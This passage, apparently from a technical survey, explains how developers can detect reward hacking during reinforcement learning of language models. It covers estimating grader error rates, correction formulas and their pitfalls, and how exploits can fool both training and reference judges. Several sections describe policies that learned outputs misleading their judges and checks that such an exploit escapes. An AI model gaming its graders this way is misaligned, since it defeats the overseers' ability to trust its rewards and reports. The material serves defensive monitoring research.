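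Their results also suggest that judges of very different quality share some weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrongful credits as the stronger training verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, but the two made a nearly identical mix of mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the mistakes reflect the difficulty of the grading task rather than the weaknesses of one model. However, OpenAI made both verifiers, so similarities between its models could also explain the pattern.

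The clearest case of an exploit that carried over to the reference judge comes from training without gold answers. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Liu and colleagues (2026) in which policies exploited training judges of every size when those judges gave verdicts without reasoning. A separate judge, set aside for evaluation, could detect these exploits. Training with judges that reasoned first removed them, but the policy learned outputs that also misled the evaluation judge, and it won 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons on the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2.

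Math graders can compare outputs with a gold answer, which leaves less room for an exploit of this kind. A developer can reduce the risk further by regrading the outputs with a strict rule-based checker, whose errors come from parsing and formatting. If the training verifier and the reference judge both accept a growing share of outputs that the rules reject, the cause could be a harmless new answer format or an exploit that works on both. The developer should read some of those outputs to find out which.

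## How the reference checker's own errors distort the trend

Strict rules reject some correct answers and LLM judges accept some wrong ones, so part of the disagreement between the training grader and the reference checker comes from the reference checker's own errors. That part changes as the model improves, so disagreement can rise during a run with no reward hacking or stay flat while an exploit spreads.

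### The expected rate of disputed acceptances

Let $p$ be the model's true accuracy. Each grader has two error rates (here $a$ and $b$ are rates, not the counts they stood for earlier):

| | Accepts a wrong answer | Rejects a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training verifier | $a$ | $b$ |
| Reference checker | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |

Assume for now that the graders err independently given the truth. In other words, for someone who already knows whether an answer is correct, one grader's verdict gives no information about the other's. A correct answer then becomes a disputed acceptance with probability $(1-b)\beta$, and a wrong answer with probability $a(1-\alpha)$. As a fraction of all outputs, disputed acceptances are

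$$D = p(1-b)\beta + (1-p)\,a\,(1-\alpha)$$

In terms of the same error rates, the disputed share and the apparent false-positive rate are

$$\text{disputed share} = \frac{D}{p(1-b)+(1-p)a} \qquad \text{apparent false-positive rate} = \frac{D}{p\beta+(1-p)(1-\alpha)}$$

### A rising curve without an exploit

Suppose the training verifier is perfect, and the reference checker never accepts a wrong answer but rejects 14% of correct ones, which is the average for the string-based grader in Huang and colleagues' tests. Then $a=b=\alpha=0$ and $\beta=0.14$.

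| True accuracy | Disputed share | Reward gap | Apparent false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14% | 4.2 points | 5.7% |
| 50% | 14% | 7.0 points | 12.3% |
| 70% | 14% | 9.8 points | 24.6% |
| 90% | 14% | 12.6 points | 55.8% |

The training verifier has accepted no wrong answers, yet two of the three measures rise steeply. As accuracy rises, the reference checker sees more correct answers, some of which it rejects by mistake, and fewer wrong ones. At 90% accuracy, more than half of the checker's rejections are mistakes.

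A lenient judge can distort the reward gap even more. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Its average score is too high when true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above. If the training verifier were perfect and this judge were the reference checker, the reference reward would rise from 48% to only 84% as accuracy rose from 30% to 90%. The reward gap would go from −18 to +6 points, which would look much like a growing exploit.

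The disputed share stays flat in the table only because $\beta$ is constant there. In practice, $\beta$ is an average over many kinds of answer, and the mix changes as the model improves and starts to solve different problems. The string normaliser in Xin's audit rejected 35.1% of rewritten square roots, but 2.1% of rewrites that changed only the LaTeX math-mode markers. Suppose a checker rejects 3% of correct integers and 30% of correct algebraic expressions. If expressions make up 10% of correct answers early in training and 40% later, $\beta$ rises from 5.7% to 13.8%. The disputed share rises too, even though the only change is that the model has improved.

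Harder problems can have the same effect. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter. That verifier works without gold answers, so a checker that has them would probably show a smaller difference.

### Correcting for known error rates

Only some disputed acceptances are real errors. In a coding example from Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers inspected programs that passed the MBPP benchmark's original tests but failed an extended set, and found that only about half were wrong.

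If the developer knows $\alpha$ and $\beta$, it's possible to estimate this fraction without reading every output. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and Rogan and Gladen gave the standard solution in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Let $s$ be the disputed share and $q$ the fraction of accepted answers that are actually wrong. The reference checker flags wrong answers at rate $1-\alpha$ and correct ones at rate $\beta$, so

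$$s = q(1-\alpha) + (1-q)\beta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q = \frac{s-\beta}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

Suppose the reference checker disputes 15% of accepted answers, and $\alpha=0.02$. The result depends heavily on $\beta$:

| Assumed $\beta$ | Accepted answers that are wrong | Disputed acceptances that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.8% | 70% |
| 0.10 | 5.7% | 37% |
| 0.14 | 1.2% | 8% |
| 0.16 | −1.2% | impossible |

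With $\beta=0.10$, about 57 of 1,000 accepted answers are wrong and 943 are correct. The checker flags 56 of the wrong answers and 94 of the correct ones, for a total of 150. If $\beta$ is 0.14 instead, the same 150 flags give an estimated number of wrong answers that is almost four fifths lower.

Estimates below 0 or above 1, like the one in the last row, occur when the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed result (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026, *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*). It is common to replace negative estimates with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does. A developer who monitors training should keep the negative number, because a clearly negative one suggests that the assumed $\beta$ is too high for that checkpoint.

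The corrected figure is also much less certain than the raw one. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant survey participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. About four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the test's false-alarm rate, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 people without HIV.

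For a math grader, $\beta$ corresponds to that false-alarm rate. If a developer regrades 1,000 accepted answers and estimates $\beta=0.10$ from 200 hand-labelled correct answers, the 95% interval around 5.7% is about ±5 points. Increasing the number of regraded answers to 10,000 narrows it only to ±4.5 points, while increasing the number of labelled correct answers to 1,000 instead narrows it to ±3.2. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample of correct and wrong answers, then spending the remaining labels on whichever kind narrows the interval most. Here, almost all of the remaining labels would go to correct answers.

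### Error rates measured once may not carry over

Lee and colleagues show that the correction can survive a change in the mix of outputs, but only if the judge's errors depend solely on whether an answer is correct. Measuring $\alpha$ and $\beta$ before training and using the same values throughout would save a lot of labelling, but it relies on this condition. *From case counts to probability sampling*, which simulates weekly disease surveillance, states a similar condition, that the test's characteristics stay constant. Random errors satisfy it, but most errors of real math checkers are systematic and don't.

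*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly a judge's errors can distort a comparison between models. Mistral Large graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions in the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge was much worse at distinguishing correct from wrong answers for Gemma than for Qwen.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead in biology | Points | 95% interval |
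|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

Correcting with the same error rates for both models made the estimate worse than no correction. Checking first that error rates are stable doesn't fully prevent this. On math questions, the judge's quality did not clearly differ between the two models, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was really 0.3 points ahead.

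Two checkpoints from the same run are probably more alike than two models from different companies. Fiedler also shows that the bias grows in proportion to $1/J$, where $J=1-\alpha-\beta$. For Gemma's biology answers $J$ was 0.09, so this factor was above 10, while for the checker in the worked example it is only about 1.1. But the share of wrong answers that a developer wants to detect may be just a few percent, so even a small change in $\beta$ matters. Here is a hypothetical run with $\alpha=0.02$ throughout:

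| | Step 100 | Step 400 | Step 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed share | 8% | 15% | 20% |
| $\beta$ on labelled outputs from that step | 6% | 12% | 18% |
| Estimated wrong, using $\beta$ from step 100 | 2.2% | 9.8% | 15.2% |
| Estimated wrong, using each step's own $\beta$ | 2.2% | 3.5% | 2.5% |

The correction appears to confirm a sevenfold rise in wrong acceptances when it uses the old $\beta$, but shows no clear rise with current values. The developer therefore has to re-estimate $\beta$ on labelled outputs from several checkpoints, including at least one after any sharp bend in the curve.

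One way to reduce the manual work is to send about 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects to a small verifier model, as Gupta and Joshi report from a study on correcting noisy rewards. This gives a running estimate of the false-negative rate, but the small model's own errors affect the estimate, so people should still label some outputs.

Fresh labels also permit a different estimator, PPI++. It takes the share of wrong answers in the labelled sample and adjusts it if the disputed share in that sample differs from the disputed share in all accepted outputs:

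$$\hat q = q_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(s_{\text{all}} - s_{\text{labelled}})$$

When the checker's verdicts are uninformative, the weight $\lambda$ is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the labels. In Fiedler's comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead in biology but overstated its lead at +14.9 points. On the math questions, PPI++ was also closer to the truth than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

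### An exploit that both graders accept

Suppose 30% of accepted answers come from an exploit and the other 70% are correct. The reference checker rejects 10% of the correct answers but accepts everything the exploit produces. The disputed share is then 7%, down from 10% before the exploit appeared, so the curve seems to show improvement. If the checker also rejected 10% of the exploit's outputs, the disputed share would stay at 10% however far the exploit spread, and both rewards would rise together, as they do when a model is learning.

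The Rogan–Gladen correction can't fix this. With $\alpha=0.02$, measured on ordinary wrong answers, it turns the 7% into −3.4%. The real $\alpha$ for the exploit's outputs is 1, but finding that out requires labelling some of them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a deployed system in which agents handle customer transactions. An LLM judge flagged no defects in a batch of conversations, so the corrected estimate was zero or less, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in the same batch.

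A random sample of accepted outputs would expose the exploit quickly, since about 30 of every 100 would be wrong. The sample has to include outputs that both graders accepted. If someone reads 100 of those and finds none wrong, the true error rate among them is probably below 3%.

Sending only the disputed outputs to a third judge is a form of what epidemiologists call discrepancy analysis. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of methods for imperfect tests, says that this is typically not recommended because it gives biased estimates. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, researchers ran a third test on 86 disputed results. It agreed with the new test in 55 cases and with the established one in 31, but the researchers concluded that this did not show which result was right. A third LLM judge can also be wrong, and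 if it sees only disputed outputs, it cannot catch an exploit that both graders accept.

### Why two graders make the same mistakes

Graders can fail on the same outputs even if their code and training have little in common, because some outputs are hard for any grader. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, give the medical equivalent: a severe infection is easier for every test to detect. They add that tests based on the same mechanism are unlikely to be independent. Let $c_1$ be the covariance between the two graders' mistakes on correct answers and $c_0$ the covariance on wrong answers. The rate of disputed acceptances becomes

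$$D = p\,[(1-b)\beta - c_1] + (1-p)\,[a(1-\alpha) - c_0]$$

If the graders tend to make mistakes on the same outputs, both covariances are positive and reduce disagreement. The training verifier then looks more accurate than it is.

*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example of how large this effect can be. The example compares a new test that detects 80% of infections with an older test that detects only half of them but never gives a false alarm. If the two tests' results correlate at 0.4 among infected people, the new test appears to detect 96% of infections. For math graders with the same numbers, a training verifier that accepts 20% of wrong answers would have an apparent false-positive rate of only 4%.

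If the two graders share extraction code, their errors are dependent because the extractor's mistakes affect both. Using related judges also makes the errors dependent, since the same wording can mislead both.

Shared gold answers are harder to deal with because errors in them can also corrupt the labels used to estimate $\beta$. A person who compares the response with a wrong gold answer, without solving the problem, will approve the same wrong response as both graders. In one study from Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers built a noisy dataset from a model's answers that had been marked wrong, but 16.4% of them were correct. They had been mislabeled because of incomplete gold answers or failed equivalence checks.

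Counting verdicts more carefully can't replace hand labelling, because a training verifier and two reference checkers can produce only eight combinations of verdicts. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* points out, for three medical tests, that eight combinations are too few to estimate all the error rates and covariances at once.

### When two reference checkers bound the truth

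A strict rule-based checker tends to overstate the number of wrong acceptances, and a lenient judge tends to understate it. Suppose 60 of 1,000 accepted answers are wrong, a true error rate of 6%. If the rule-based checker rejects all 60 plus 14% of the 940 correct answers, the measured error rate is 19.2%. If the judge rejects 48 of the wrong answers and no correct ones, the measured rate is 4.8%.

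The strict checker gives an upper bound on the share of accepted answers that are wrong if it wrongly rejects at least as many of those answers as it wrongly accepts. The judge gives a lower bound if it wrongly rejects no more of them than it wrongly accepts. The two checkers don't have to be independent, since each bound depends on only one checker's errors.

If an exploit fools both checkers, the true hacking rate can exceed the upper bound. If all 1,000 accepted answers are correct, the range is 0–14%. If 300 of them come from an exploit that both checkers accept, the range narrows to 0–9.8%, even though the true rate is 30%. A narrow range therefore doesn't show that the estimate is accurate.

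The lower bound is more likely to fail in a healthy run. Suppose only 5 of the 1,000 accepted answers are wrong and the judge rejects 3% of correct ones. It would then dispute about 3.5% of accepted answers, seven times the true rate. So a lenient judge can dispute a few percent of accepted answers even when almost none are wrong.

Another option is to combine the verdicts. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives limits for two combined tests and attributes them to Pepe. The table applies these limits to rules that catch 98% of wrong accepted answers and a judge that catches 85%. The ranges allow for any degree of dependence between the rules and the judge.

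| What counts as a rejection | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The rules reject | 98% | 14% |
| The judge rejects | 85% | 3% |
| Either rejects | 98–100% | 14–17% |
| Both reject | 83–85% | 0–3% |

Requiring both checkers to reject an output is useful for following a trend. If the rules' false-negative rate rises from 6% to 18%, as in the hypothetical run above, the combined checker still flags at most 3% of correct answers, provided the judge's rate holds steady. But the combined checker misses any exploit that the judge accepts, including contentless responses that the rules would have caught. It makes sense to plot the outputs that both checkers reject and to read a random sample of those that only the rules reject.

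### Separating the model's changes from the checker's

Breaking the results down by answer form removes false alarms that come from a changing mix of answers. In the earlier example, $\beta$ rose from 5.7% to 13.8% overall but stayed at 3% for integers and 30% for expressions, so separate curves would both have been flat. Edwards and colleagues likewise recommend correcting medical data with separate error rates for each group when a test's error rates differ between groups. Breaking results down this way takes more labels, and it doesn't help if the model starts writing the same kind of answer in a new notation.

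Missing verdicts can create a trend if they become more common during training. Suppose the reference checker rejects 60 of 1,000 accepted answers at both step 100 and step 400, but times out or crashes on 40 at step 100 and 120 at step 400. The disputed share rises from 10% to 18% if missing verdicts count as rejections, but stays at 6% if they count as acceptances. The share the checker would have rejected at step 400 if it had always finished is between 6% and 18%, so the developer should read some of the 120 answers to estimate it.

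Xin ran every check in its own process with a five-second limit and recorded timeouts and crashes separately from rejections. This separation matters for wrong answers too, because if crashes counted as rejections, a checker that crashed on every wrong answer would appear to have a 0% false-positive rate.

Saving the outputs from every checkpoint lets the developer regrade all of them with one frozen version of the checker. This rules out library updates, edited prompts and changes to a hosted judge as causes of the trend. The software the checker depends on has to be frozen too. Xin fixed the version of ANTLR, a parsing library, because the checkers behave differently across its versions. With a hosted judge, the developer can grade outputs from all checkpoints in one session and in random order, so that any drift in the service affects every checkpoint equally.

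$\beta$ can still change when the checker is frozen, because the model's answers change. But any trend beyond sampling noise must then come from the outputs. If someone later discovers an exploit, the developer can also write a rule that detects it and run that rule on the saved outputs from every checkpoint to find when the exploit first appeared.
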